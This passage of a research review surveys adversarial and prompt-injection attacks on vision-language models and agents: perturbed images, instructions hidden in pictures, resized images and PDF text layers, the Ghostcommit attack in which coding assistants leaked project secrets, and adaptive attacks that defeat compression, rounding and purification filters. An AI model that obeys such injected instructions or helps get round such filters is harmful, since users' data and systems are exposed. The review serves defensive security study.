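A similarity of 0.5 is a fairly lenient standard. In the scoring guide that Yuan and colleagues gave to GPT-4o, ratings from 0.5 to 0.7 mean that two descriptions have the same subject but differ in perspective or leave out details. Ratings from 0.3 to 0.5 mean that they are related but not very similar, and 1.0 means nearly identical. Yuan and colleagues report FRA-Attack's success at four thresholds:

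| Model | 0.3 (% success) | 0.5 (% success) | 0.7 (% success) | 0.9 (% success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72.3 | 46.9 | 33.6 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4 | 44.5 | 26.8 | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 76.8 | 58.5 | 12.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.1 | 72.9 | 57.3 | 12.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4 | 50.8 | 32.5 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.9 | 67.4 | 45.5 | 5.2 |

With extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 15.0% at the strictest threshold. The same attack on the same model can therefore appear to succeed almost always or only rarely, depending on the threshold.

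The right threshold depends on what the attacker wants. If the goal is to change the subject the model reports, such as making it mistake a panda for a dog, 0.5 is reasonable. A threshold of 0.9 is too strict for this, since two accurate descriptions of the same dog might not be that similar, and 0.3 is too loose. On Gemma 3 27B, four older attacks that almost never worked on other models passed the 0.3 threshold in 54–68% of cases, presumably for reasons that had little to do with the attacks. If the attacker needs the model to report particular details, the 0.9 column is probably the better guide.

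Yuan and colleagues checked the results without relying on GPT-4o's similarity ratings. They took up to three key nouns from the description of each target picture and looked for them in the description of the altered one. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned at least one of the nouns in 92% of cases, most of them in 76% and all of them in 28%. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 73%, 52% and 20%. The attack usually conveys part of the target picture, but much less often all of it.

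### From misperception to control

*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an image could let an attacker choose what a model does, not just change how it describes a picture. The image had to make the model reveal private information, or call a tool with the attacker's chosen arguments, while the user was asking for something unrelated.

Two existing gradient-based transfer attacks never succeeded on open models or on commercial ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, readable instructions written on the image got these models to make the tool call in at least 47% of cases.

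Chen and colleagues suggest that the number of possible outputs is part of the reason. A classifier might choose from 1,000 labels, but a model with a vocabulary of *N* tokens has *N*^*L* possible replies of length *L*. With Gemma 4's vocabulary, that is about 10^217 for a 40-token tool call. This count exaggerates the difficulty because many tokens in a tool call are predictable from earlier ones. But one misspelled name can make the call fail, whereas a model that describes the wrong breed of dog still counts as fooled.

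Part of the gap between misperception and control therefore comes from how attacks are scored. An attack that conveys all three key nouns in only 20–28% of cases would be an unreliable way to dictate an email address.

An attacker may also need to know less about a hidden model to make it describe a dog than to make it send an email. To get the description, the attacker gives the photograph features that many vision encoders associate with dogs. The hidden model's developer has already trained it to turn such features into words about dogs, so the attacker doesn't need to know how its adapter works. Photographs have no features that naturally correspond to a command to send an email. If the attacker can't write the command in the picture, they need embeddings that happen to have the same effect, and these may differ from one adapter to the next. This explanation fits Gupta and colleagues'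 experiments and the recognizable shapes in UltraBreak's images, but nobody has tested it directly on commercial models.

The evidence on control is also less thorough. Chen and colleagues didn't test the methods that work best for misperception, and a stronger attack might succeed where those two failed. *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ding, Xia and colleagues, 2026) combines faint written instructions with a computed alteration that strengthens them, and reports better results than earlier methods on several commercial models. Because the written instructions supply the meaning, this is only weak evidence that pixel changes alone can carry a command. *MIRAGE* calls its transfer to models with hidden weights "inherently limited", because it restricts the attack to small areas and keeps the changes hard to notice.

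An attacker can do harm by making a model misperceive an image, even without getting it to follow a command. If an assistant approves product listings or checks photographs for an insurance claim, a wrong description may be enough. The tests used photographs of everyday scenes, so they are less informative about documents, and Yuan and colleagues say their method isn't designed for line drawings or screenshots full of text. The evidence that an attack can make a model mistake a dog for a panda is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it can make a model read "open" on a notice that says "closed".

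## Attacks that need no gradients, through images or plain text

An attacker who wants a model to follow an instruction in a picture can write the instruction there. This takes little skill and no access to the model's weights or gradients, and a model that can read a station notice can read the instruction too. Written instructions would still get through if developers blocked every computed alteration of an image, and attackers could still use plain text if developers removed images altogether. The benefit of either step therefore depends on how well these simpler attacks work.

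### Words drawn in a picture

Gong, Ran and colleagues (2025), in *FigStep*, put forbidden requests into pictures as black words on a white background and added a typed message that looked harmless. They tried 500 harmful questions on six open models, made five attempts at each, and counted a question as a success if any of the five replies contained forbidden material. The pictures succeeded on 82.5% of questions, compared with 44.8% when the questions were typed normally.

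The results from one model, CogVLM, inflate the difference. It gave harmful answers to only 8.2% of the typed questions, mostly because it replied that there was no information in the image. Without CogVLM, the averages are 52% for typed questions and 82% for pictures.

FigStep also rewords each request, which might have helped by itself. Gong and colleagues checked this on 50 questions by typing all the words that FigStep splits between the picture and the message:

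| Model | Original question, typed (% success) | FigStep's words, all typed (% success) | FigStep with its picture (% success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 32 | 60 | 92 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 18 | 30 | 90 |
| CogVLM | 10 | 0 | 82 |

Rewording accounts for almost half of the rise on LLaVA and a sixth of it on MiniGPT-4. A picture alone wasn't enough either, as the researchers succeeded on 0%, 26% and 4% of questions when they put the original question in a picture and asked the model to answer it.

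Gong and colleagues blame the safety training. The language models inside these systems had learned to refuse typed requests, but the developers who added the vision encoders had not trained them to refuse the same requests in a picture. For example, the developers of MiniGPT-4 trained only the adapter between the vision encoder and the language model. This weakness is different from the one that gradient attacks exploit, because a short sentence in large type uses almost none of the fine detail in an image. Developers can reduce it by including pictures of text in safety training, without making the input coarser.

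### Instructions that people overlook

A third party has more reason than a jailbreaker to put words in a picture. Chen and colleagues hijacked commercial models with readable instructions on an image, but could not do so with gradient attacks. The user may read those instructions too, so several groups have looked for writing that a model can read but a person will miss.

The security team at Brave, a browser company, found that AI browsers could pick up instructions from screenshots in which the user saw nothing unusual (Willison, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*). DeepKeep, a security company, demonstrated a picture that looks blank but carries an instruction. Antipov (2026) reports in *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ* ("A picture that looks empty is a full command for AI") that the picture could make a model create an extra administrator account.

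Two researchers at the security firm Trail of Bits exploited the way many services shrink uploaded pictures. Gigarefurb's *Hackers can hide AI prompt injection attacks in resized images* describes text that is invisible in the original file and appears only in the smaller copy that the model receives, so the user approves the picture without seeing the text. A service could show users the smaller copy, though few people would inspect it.

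Written instructions can also cause misperception. Clusmann and colleagues tested this in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Nature Communications, 2025). They placed instructions in medical images and made 594 attacks on four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All four were susceptible, and some of the instructions were hard for a person to notice. An attacker would need access to the hospital's images, and could use that access to swap two patients' scans instead, but a written instruction works without any knowledge of medicine or of the model.

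An image can carry instructions without containing any words. NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* shows models solving picture puzzles and treating the answers as commands. Icons of a printer, a waving person and a globe led a model to write a program that prints "Hello, World", and other sequences led a model to read or delete a file. A filter that searches images for written text would miss these instructions. NVIDIA attributes the attack to early fusion, but a model that received a good written description of the icons might well solve the same puzzle. The demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but NVIDIA gives no success rates.

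### The PNG file and the coding assistants

In July 2026 the academic ASSET Research Group demonstrated Ghostcommit, an attack that uses a PNG image against AI coding assistants. The attack begins with a pull request, a proposed code change that people and AI reviewers examine before accepting it.

The researchers first wrote the instruction to leak secrets as plain text. *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images to Exploit AI Agents*, from Cyber Security News, reports that AI reviewers caught it at once and flagged it as high severity. The researchers then moved the instruction into a picture and added an innocent-looking text file that referred coding assistants to the picture. The reviewers missed this version. Later, while doing an unrelated task, an assistant opened the picture, read the project's secret files and copied their contents into the code in disguised form.

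The result depended heavily on the software around the model. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) reports that the same Claude Sonnet model leaked the secrets in two coding tools, Cursor and Antigravity, but refused in a third, Claude Code, as did every other model the researchers tried there.

The image mainly served to hide the instruction from the reviewers. The demonstration gives no evidence that the coding assistant was more likely to follow instructions in an image than in text, and the attack still needed a text file to direct the assistant to the image. A reviewer that read every image in a pull request might have stopped the attack.

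Attackers can also hide instructions in text. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave an algebra quiz in PDF form to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The printed page had five problems and an optional challenge, but the file's text layer, which software reads and people don't see, contained a sixth problem and several stranger requests. Both assistants ignored most of the strange requests but solved the sixth problem, and Claude remarked that it wasn't on the printed page. Howard ran each assistant once on the altered quiz and once on a clean copy, which is too few runs to estimate a failure rate. In this case an image would have been safer than text, because a model given only a picture of the page would not have received the extra problem.

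Claude Code resisted Ghostcommit, but in one researcher's test, a web page it had been asked to summarize caused it to run the attacker's code up to 80% of the time (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*). Anthropic replied that the behaviour was working as designed.

### Skilled people with both channels

The most direct comparison of text and image attacks that need no gradients comes from 26 professional red teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. They wrote 726 prompts seeking help with illegal acts, disinformation or unethical behaviour. The prompts formed 363 pairs that each used the same strategy, with one prompt in text only and the other combining text with an image.

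Seventeen annotators rated the 2,904 replies from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Pixtral 12B and Qwen VL Plus without knowing which model wrote each one. On average, text-only prompts produced some harmful content in 35% of cases and prompts with images in 31%. The rates for individual models are less trustworthy. For GPT-4o, the study's main text gives 4.3% for text-only prompts and 6.7% for prompts with images, but its appendix gives 30% and 9%.

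In February 2026 the researchers published results for the same prompts on four later models, with 12 annotators. Here the main text and the appendix agree:

| Model | Text only (% harmful) | With an image (% harmful) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 19 |
| Pixtral Large | 60 | 50 |
| Qwen Omni | 33 | 35 |

Only Pixtral Large showed a sizeable difference between channels, with text being more effective against it. Overall, the GPT and Claude models produced harmful content more often than their predecessors and refused less often. A model that refuses nearly everything scores well on this test, so some of the rise in harmful content may result from reducing needless refusals.

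These figures understate what images can do. In 211 of the 363 image prompts, the harmful request was in the typed text and the picture was harmless. Only 89 prompts put words in the image, and none used a computed alteration. The red teamers also had one attempt per prompt and couldn't adapt to a model's reply. The study shows that a skilled person working by hand gains little from an image, but it didn't test attacks that use gradients.

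Refusing images could lower an attacker's success rate even though text and image prompts succeed about equally often. GPT-5's unrounded rates are 26.2% for text and 27.4% with images. An attacker who tried both versions of each prompt would succeed in between 27.4% and 53.6% of cases, depending on how often both worked on the same request. Refusing images would therefore lower that rate by 1 to 27 percentage points. The two versions asked for much the same thing in much the same way, so the true reduction is probably well below 27 points, but the published averages aren't enough to determine it.

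### Go programs

The game of Go is a good test of whether a small, discrete input protects a system. A board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, so a position holds at most 572 bits. A photograph 224 pixels square holds about 2,000 times as many. An attacker can't shift a stone slightly and can legally add only one per turn.

Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They trained an opponent by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent could query KataGo's network, but they didn't compute gradients through that network. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

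The attacking program beat KataGo without playing Go well. Its most effective strategy lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones, which the attacker then surrounds. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. The strategy also worked against other strong Go programs without further training, and expert human players learned to use it without a computer's help.

Attempts to repair the weakness have had limited success. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training KataGo on positions from the known attack, repeatedly training it against new attackers, and replacing its network with one of a different design. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood an opponent newly trained against the defended program. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring.

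The Go attack therefore shows that an attack can succeed without finely graded inputs. It is weaker evidence about how vulnerable a language model is through text, because a Go opponent can steer the position over hundreds of moves and practise against its target without limit. Finding the attack also took far more computation than finding a typical adversarial image.

### Developers' tests of prompt injection

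Developers have begun to publish prompt-injection rates for different kinds of agent, and some of these suggest at first sight that visual input is much more dangerous than text. VentureBeat reported figures from the system card, a document of test results, that Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. Against an agent that operates a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's added safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

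The attacker's success depended heavily on the number of attempts, but the attempts weren't independent. If each had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would succeed within 12 attempts about 90% of the time and would almost never fail 200 times. Instead, the agent resisted all 200 attempts in about a fifth of the cases, so it was easy to hijack in some situations and consistently resistant in others.

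The two environments differ in more than their inputs. An agent that operates a whole computer has more tools to misuse and more places to meet a stranger's text than one in a restricted coding environment. Comparing successive models on the screen-reading test is fairer. *Prompt Injection Robustness* gives the rates for a single attempt, including those for Mythos Preview, a later Claude model:

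| Model | With extended reasoning (% success) | Without (% success) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8 | 20.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0 | 14.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.43 | 0.39 |

With extended reasoning, the attack success rate fell about 40-fold from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, although both operated a computer through its screen. Most of Opus 4.6's weakness was therefore avoidable, even for a model that reads screenshots. On a separate test of 14 models, *Prompt Injection Robustness* reports a success rate after 100 attempts of 4.8% against Mythos Preview and up to 75.6% against Gemini models, so the choice of model can evidently matter as much as the choice of input.

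Browser agents, which may use a page's text as well as its appearance, show a similar improvement. In tests of its 2025 models, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. Without safeguards, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 and 13.8% against Sonnet 4.5. With improved safeguards, the rates were 1.4% and 1.9%. For the newer Opus 5, The Decoder reports no successes in 129 browser scenarios. The two sets of tests use different measures of success, so their results can't be combined into one trend.

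A result of zero in 129 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, even if real attacks resemble the test. On a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 resisted attacks better than its predecessor in coding, computer use and browser use, as one would expect if training made the model generally less likely to follow instructions from strangers.

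The rates by type of agent all come from Anthropic models that predate Claude Fable 5.2. Written instructions are the natural way to test such agents, but a low success rate for attacks that use them is no evidence that a model would resist a computed image.

### How much of the danger is specific to continuous inputs

Gradient attacks on images seem to account for a small share of jailbreaks of commercial models. The red teamers did about as well with text as with images, and jailbreak images computed with gradients have so far transferred poorly to the best models whose weights are not public. Blocking these attacks would inconvenience people who attack open models, but they could search for text strings instead, or use their access to the weights to retrain the model not to refuse.

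Blocking gradient attacks would also remove little of the danger of hijacked actions that researchers have demonstrated, because attackers do better by writing the instruction down. Removing images would do more, since it would block written instructions in pictures and remove a hiding place that fooled the reviewers in the Ghostcommit demonstration. It would help most with an assistant that strangers can reach only with pictures.

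Misperception is the main exception, because computed images often make even recent commercial models misdescribe what the image shows. Clusmann and colleagues found that written labels can also mislead a model, but a person looking closely or a filter searching for text can find a label, whereas a faint alteration spread over the whole photograph contains no words to find.

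## Making inputs coarser by compression, fewer colour levels or image tokens

A faint alteration spread across a photograph is made of detail that people don't notice, so an operator might remove it by discarding such detail from every image before the model receives it. The operator could compress the file heavily, round the colours to fewer levels, or use fewer image tokens, the embeddings that represent a picture in the model's input.

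Making inputs coarser is attractive because many conversations about pictures need little detail. Someone who asks what to plant in their garden would probably get much the same advice from a 1-kilobyte copy of the photograph as from the 500-kilobyte original. The main objection is that researchers have often proposed simple filters that stopped existing attacks, and others have then broken those filters by designing new attacks around them.

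### What rounding removes

If an operator rounds every pixel value to one of 16 levels, spaced 17 apart from 0 to 255, a value of 137 becomes 136. An attacker who can change each value by up to 16 before rounding can move 137 anywhere from 121 to 153, which then rounds to 119, 136 or 153. The attacker can reach three levels from 15 of every 17 starting values and two levels from the rest. In an image 224 pixels square, rounding reduces the number of bits the attacker can hide from about 760,000 to about 230,000.

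With only four levels, spaced 85 apart, the attacker can change a rounded value only if the original lies close to a boundary between levels. About 38% of values do, which leaves room for about 57,000 hidden bits.

These totals are only upper limits on the attacker's control, and rounding may not reduce how far they can push the model towards a particular answer. With four levels, most changes of 16 disappear, but a value just below a boundary jumps by 85. If the values are evenly spread, raising them all by 16 carries 16 in every 85 over a boundary, so the average rise after rounding is

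(16/85) × 85 = 16

This is the same as without rounding. In the simple linear model described earlier, the attacker could still shift the score by about 9.4.

Heavy compression limits the attacker more, because it caps the size of the whole image file. A 1-kilobyte file holds 8,000 bits. At the rate Fort measured, that is enough to dictate 20 to 32 tokens, which may be more than a jailbreak needs. This rough estimate suggests that even a tiny image file has room for an attack.

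### Why the early defences failed

*Feature Squeezing* (2017) proposed reducing colour depth to protect image classifiers. It argued that ordinary images contain many shades that don't help anyone recognize an object, so removing them should leave attackers fewer opportunities without making the classifier less accurate.

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested this with attacks that took the rounding into account. On handwritten digits, the attacks succeeded on every image, even when the defence turned each pixel fully black or fully white. The defence did force the attacker to make larger changes, raising the average distance between the original and altered images from 1.38 to 3.86. But digits are close to a best case for rounding. Most of their pixels are already nearly black or nearly white, far from the cutoff between the two, while photographs contain many intermediate values.

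In 2018 Buckman and colleagues proposed a more elaborate scheme called thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. They hoped to break the network's roughly linear behaviour, which lets many small changes add up. On small photographs attacked with a budget of about 8, they reported 50% accuracy, or 80% with adversarial training.

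*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that this kind of defence hides the gradient without removing the weakness. For example, if rounding turns pixel values of 137 and 138 both into 136, the gradient there is zero, and an attacker can't use it to decide whether to raise or lower the value.

Their solution was to use a smooth stand-in for the rounding step. The attacker runs the rounded image through the classifier as usual, but calculates the gradient as if the rounding had changed nothing:

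∇*f*(*g*(*x*)) ≈ ∇*f*, evaluated at *g*(*x*)

Here *g* is the rounding step and *f* is the classifier. The estimate is slightly wrong each time but usually good enough to follow. The attacker keeps an unrounded copy of the image and adds small changes to it over many steps. Once the value that started at 137 reaches 145, its rounded value jumps from 136 to 153.

With a stand-in designed for thermometer encoding, accuracy under attack fell from 50% to 0%. The version with adversarial training fell from 80% to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. Buckman and colleagues had trained their network on attacks that were too weak to prepare it for a better one. In their own tests, attacks that used the defended network's weights reduced accuracy only to 80%, while images computed on a different network reduced it to 67%. This was a warning sign, because an attacker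 with more information should not do worse.

Athalye and colleagues also defeated defences that compress the image as a JPEG, reduce its colour depth, or randomly crop and rescale it. The attacker gets around random changes by averaging the gradient over many random versions of the image. An earlier paper had reported more than 60% accuracy for its strongest filters, and the new attack reduced this to 0%. They examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on hiding the gradient. They broke six of these completely and the other partially. They argue that a defence does not make a model more robust if it only slows an attack from one second to ten.

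### Filters on vision-language models

The experiments from 2017 and 2018 used image classifiers, but filters can fail in the same way on vision-language models. *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared attacks computed without knowledge of a filter with attacks adapted to it. The target was PandaGPT, an open model, and the attacker had to make it produce a fixed sentence:

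| Filter | Attack not adapted (% success) | Attack adapted (% success) |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 75 | 0 | 93.0 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 0 | 88.5 |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 0 | 82.5 |
| Slight blur | 29.5 | 98.0 |
| Strong blur | 0 | 97.0 |
| 64 levels per colour | 98.9 | 99.0 |
| 32 levels per colour | 82.0 | 98.8 |
| 16 levels per colour | 0 | 99.0 |

The success rates of the adapted attacks may be higher than an attacker could achieve on an ordinary model, because the researchers had planted a weakness in PandaGPT's adapter beforehand and allowed a budget of 32. Still, rounding to 16 colour levels seemed a perfect defence until the researchers adapted the attack to it. Only heavier JPEG compression noticeably reduced the success of adapted attacks, and they still worked more than four times out of five.

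An attacker who doesn't need to keep the changes faint can also put the attack into features that compression preserves. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tested such images on two models that control robots. Under very heavy JPEG compression (quality 10), the attack still succeeded 90% of the time on one model and 100% on the other. Without an attack, the robots failed 23% and 14% of the time. Words written in a picture also survive any compression that leaves them readable.

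Jia and colleagues tested six filters on commercial models, using their attack that makes a model describe a different picture and two older attacks. They used 100 pairs of images for each of six models. (The undefended success rate of their own attack was therefore higher here than the 75.0% they measured on 1,000 pairs.)

| Filter | M-Attack-v2 (% success) | MPCAttack (% success) | New attack (% success) |
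|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 69.0 | 85.5 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 55.7 | 64.0 | 80.3 |
| 16 levels per colour | 50.8 | 60.5 | 77.8 |
| Total-variation minimization | 49.5 | 56.7 | 73.7 |
| ComDefend | 37.0 | 39.3 | 61.8 |
| Median filtering | 34.3 | 38.2 | 60.5 |
| DISCO | 29.7 | 38.2 | 58.7 |

Total-variation minimization smooths the image, and median filtering replaces each pixel value with the middle value of its three-by-three neighbourhood. ComDefend and DISCO are networks trained to clean images. Median filtering worked almost as well as DISCO and is much simpler.

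Jia and colleagues don't report adapting their attack to any of these filters, although they designed it to survive changes in brightness and colour. An attacker who knew which filter a service used could probably do better than the results in the table. Improved attacks have also offset much of the filters' benefit. The new attack succeeded nearly as often against DISCO as M-Attack-v2 did with no filter.

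JPEG compression completely stopped the attack on PandaGPT when the attack wasn't adapted to it, but barely affected the attack on commercial models. This is likely because Jia and colleagues computed the images for the commercial models using five different vision models at once. An alteration that works on all five probably depends less on fine details that compression would destroy. If so, filters are least useful against the attacks that an outsider can use on a model with hidden weights.

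However, adapting a transfer attack may not always help. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that M-Attack, an older attack, stayed at an average success rate of 38% under JPEG compression even when the researchers optimized it over randomly transformed images. An adaptation aimed specifically at JPEG might do better than this general one.

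Compression may work better against attacks that try to control a model than against those that make it misperceive an input, because control depends on finer adjustments to the input. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) found that JPEG compression consistently weakened its attack, but none of the five defences it tested stopped the attack completely.

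### Models that turn images into tokens

A model can also make images coarser internally by converting them into tokens from a fixed list. Q-MLLM, a research model designed to resist attacks, reduces a 336-by-336-pixel image from 2.7 million bits to 576 tokens, each chosen from 16,000 possibilities. The tokens hold about 8,000 bits, the same as the 1-kilobyte file. If text is harder to attack because it is discrete, converting images into tokens should make them harder to attack too.

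Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, tested this on Chameleon, an early-fusion model from Meta. Its tokenizer turns an image into 1,024 lists of numbers, then replaces each list with the nearest entry in a learned table. Like rounding, this replacement gives the attacker no useful gradient, so they trained a small network to approximate it with a smooth function. One version predicts which token the tokenizer would choose, and the other predicts the resulting embedding directly.

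They computed a separate image for each of 80 harmful requests, and compared the images with text strings from greedy coordinate search:

| Attack | With the stand-in (% success) | With the real tokenizer (% success) |
|---|---|---|
| Image, predicting tokens | 71.3 | 47.5 |
| Image, predicting embeddings | 70.0 | 0 |
| Text | not needed | 63.8 |

Rando and colleagues conclude that image attacks work better than text attacks, but this is true only when the stand-in for the tokenizer remains in the model. A picture uploaded to a deployed system goes through the real tokenizer, and there the text attack did better, though it took about 2.6 times as much computation. Their result for a single image that works on many requests has the same problem. The image reached 72.5%, compared with 50.0% for a single text string, but they made it with the version of the stand-in whose images had failed completely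 on the real tokenizer.

The tokenizer therefore seems to have made images harder to attack, though far from safe. A better stand-in might push the figure above 47.5%, since the result depended heavily on how confidently the stand-in chose between tokens. Other settings gave between 0% and 36%.

The most encouraging result came from Circuit Breakers, a defence that leaves the image unchanged and trains the model to disrupt its own internal activity when it begins to produce harmful content. Although its training used only text, it reduced the success of image attacks to between 0% and 3.8%, and of text attacks to 10%, though images computed to work on many requests still succeeded up to 10% of the time. When attacked, the protected model often produced harmless but useless gibberish. Rando and colleagues recomputed the attacks on the protected model, a stronger test than reusing old images,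 but they did not design a new attack to get around the defence.

In *Q-MLLM*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) report much stronger protection from image tokens in their own model, also called Q-MLLM. The model resisted every attempt by one gradient attack, even when the attacker could change pixels without limit, and 97.5% of attempts by another. LLaVA-1.5, an ordinary open model, resisted 26.2% and 50.0% respectively.

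Zhao and colleagues say these results occur because the conversion to tokens blocks the gradient. Athalye and colleagues showed how to get around this kind of protection. Both attacks were designed for models without such a step, so they may have failed only because they had no useful gradient to follow. Zhao and colleagues had to use an approximate gradient to train the conversion step, and an attacker could try the same.

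Converting images into tokens has also failed to prevent misperception. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) attacked a language model that receives images through a tokenizer called UniTok. The model's accuracy on questions about pictures fell from 66.9% to 10.0% with a budget of only 2, and to 6.4% with a budget of 4. In selected examples, the attacker could also choose the model's caption, including a request to transfer money to a given account.

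Picking the nearest token does not reliably absorb small changes to an image, because the encoder amplifies them first. In tests on another tokenizer, even attacks that failed to fool the model changed about 125 of an image's 128 tokens. Adversarial training of the tokenizer made the tokens much more stable and raised UniTok's accuracy at a budget of 4 to as much as 40.0%. The training therefore seems to matter more than the conversion to tokens.

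Other models keep continuous embeddings but use fewer of them, usually to save computation. This can create a new weakness, because an attacker can target the step that selects what to keep. *Still There, No Longer Seen* (2026) reports such an attack, which reduced accuracy by an average of 9.6 percentage points when the models compressed their image tokens and 5.4 points when they kept them all.

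### What coarser images cost

The cost depends mostly on whether the user needs the model to read. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding*, tested nine open models on images compressed with 11 methods. These are the average losses for Qwen2.5-VL-7B over the range of compression levels tested:

| Compression method | Reading text (points lost) | Questions about scenes (points lost) |
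|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 33.5 | 13.3 |
| ELIC, a learned method | 8.7 | 5.0 |
| RDEIC, a generative method | 40.0 | 3.2 |
| StableCodec, a generative method | 66.2 | 4.8 |

Generative methods fill in missing detail with plausible inventions, which works well for grass or brickwork but not for the digits on an invoice. The comparison between methods is only approximate because their file sizes differ.

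Zhang and colleagues found that models struggled with images compressed below about 0.1 bits per pixel. The 1-kilobyte garden photograph would stay above that limit only at about 280 pixels square or smaller, which is too small to show a page of print legibly. Larger models did not reliably lose less accuracy than smaller ones. Training a small added network on compressed images recovered some of the loss, but training cannot restore information the file no longer contains.

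Mild compression reduces performance much less. The filters in the PandaGPT experiment lowered its caption-quality score by 2% to 8%. Even so, the effects are hard to predict. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) found that barely visible differences in JPEG quality changed models' scores.

*Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) tested whether models could identify fonts. Gemini 3 Flash scored 66.7% on clean images, but its score fell by 17.3 points when the images were blurred and by 10.2 points under JPEG compression. GPT-5.2's score rose from 53.5% to 61.8% with light compression. Recognition of the text's colour stayed above 90% even in badly degraded images.

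Reducing the number of image tokens also affects some tasks more than others. *PaperScorer* (2026) describes a model that predicts from page images whether a conference will accept a scientific paper. Shrinking ten pages into one image cut the number of tokens by 63% and lowered prediction accuracy by only 2.2 points. But the share of the text that the underlying model could copy word for word fell from about 80% to 30%. The smaller image still showed the layout and figures, which were apparently enough for the prediction, but it would have been unreliable for checking quotations.

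How well a model preserves text can depend as much on which image tokens it keeps as on how many. *Carry the Fine Print* (2026) presents a method for transcribing documents that lost less than 0.2 points when it kept 75% of the image tokens. With 25%, it scored 51 points higher than RTPrune, an existing method. Transcriptions of formulas and tables degraded more than those of ordinary text.

Some recent models also cope well with heavily compressed text. *Seeing is Coding* (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro images of code at eightfold compression, and the model answered 79.5% of questions correctly, compared with 74.8% when given the code as text. However, a model may not need every character to answer questions about a program, as it usually does to run or edit one.

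An operator could limit the loss of usefulness by using coarse images by default and full detail only when a question requires reading. This would suit photographs of holidays and gardens. It would protect an assistant that handles invoices or contracts less, because a third party could put the attack in a document that the assistant has to read in full detail.

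## Cleaning inputs and training encoders to resist perturbations

Coarser inputs lose detail that the user may need. Two other approaches try to keep that detail. An operator can purify each image by passing it through a generative model that rebuilds it without the attacker's changes, or a developer can train the vision encoder to be less affected by them. Both give some protection, but initial estimates of that protection have often been far too high.

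### Rebuilding an image by diffusion

A diffusion model is an image generator trained to remove random noise from pictures. To purify an image, the operator adds noise and then has the diffusion model remove it, hoping to remove the attacker's changes too. Weili Nie and colleagues introduced the best-known version, DiffPure, in 2022.

The operator first mixes the image with noise:

noisy image = √*a* × image + √(1 − *a*) × noise

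*a* starts at 1 and falls as the operator adds noise. In a common set-up with 1,000 possible steps, purification uses the first 100, which lowers *a* to about 0.90. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, the noise then has a typical size of 0.32, or about 41 of the 255 brightness levels. This is much larger than the change an attacker with a budget of 8 can make to each value.

The diffusion model then works backwards, estimating the noise in the picture at each step and removing a little of it. The standard version also adds a smaller amount of fresh noise each time. The finished picture goes to the classifier or vision-language model.

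The noise hides the attack less well than one would expect from these numbers, because the noise's effects mostly cancel out. In the simple linear model described earlier, an attack with a budget of 8 on a 32-by-32-pixel picture would shift the score about ten times as much as the noise typically does, so much of the protection has to come from the rebuilding.

The operator also has to choose how much noise to add. Lee and Kim (2023) explain in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* that too little noise leaves the attack in place and too much erases what the picture shows. Accuracy on unattacked pictures fell steadily as they increased the noise from 30 steps to 300. In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025), DiffPure's accuracy on unattacked pictures was 91.4% at a low noise setting and 89.2% at a higher one.

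Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured the benefit on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Under a strong attack with a budget of 8, accuracy rose from 0.1% with 10 steps of noise to 8.6% with 50, 23.7% with 100 and 35.3% with 150.

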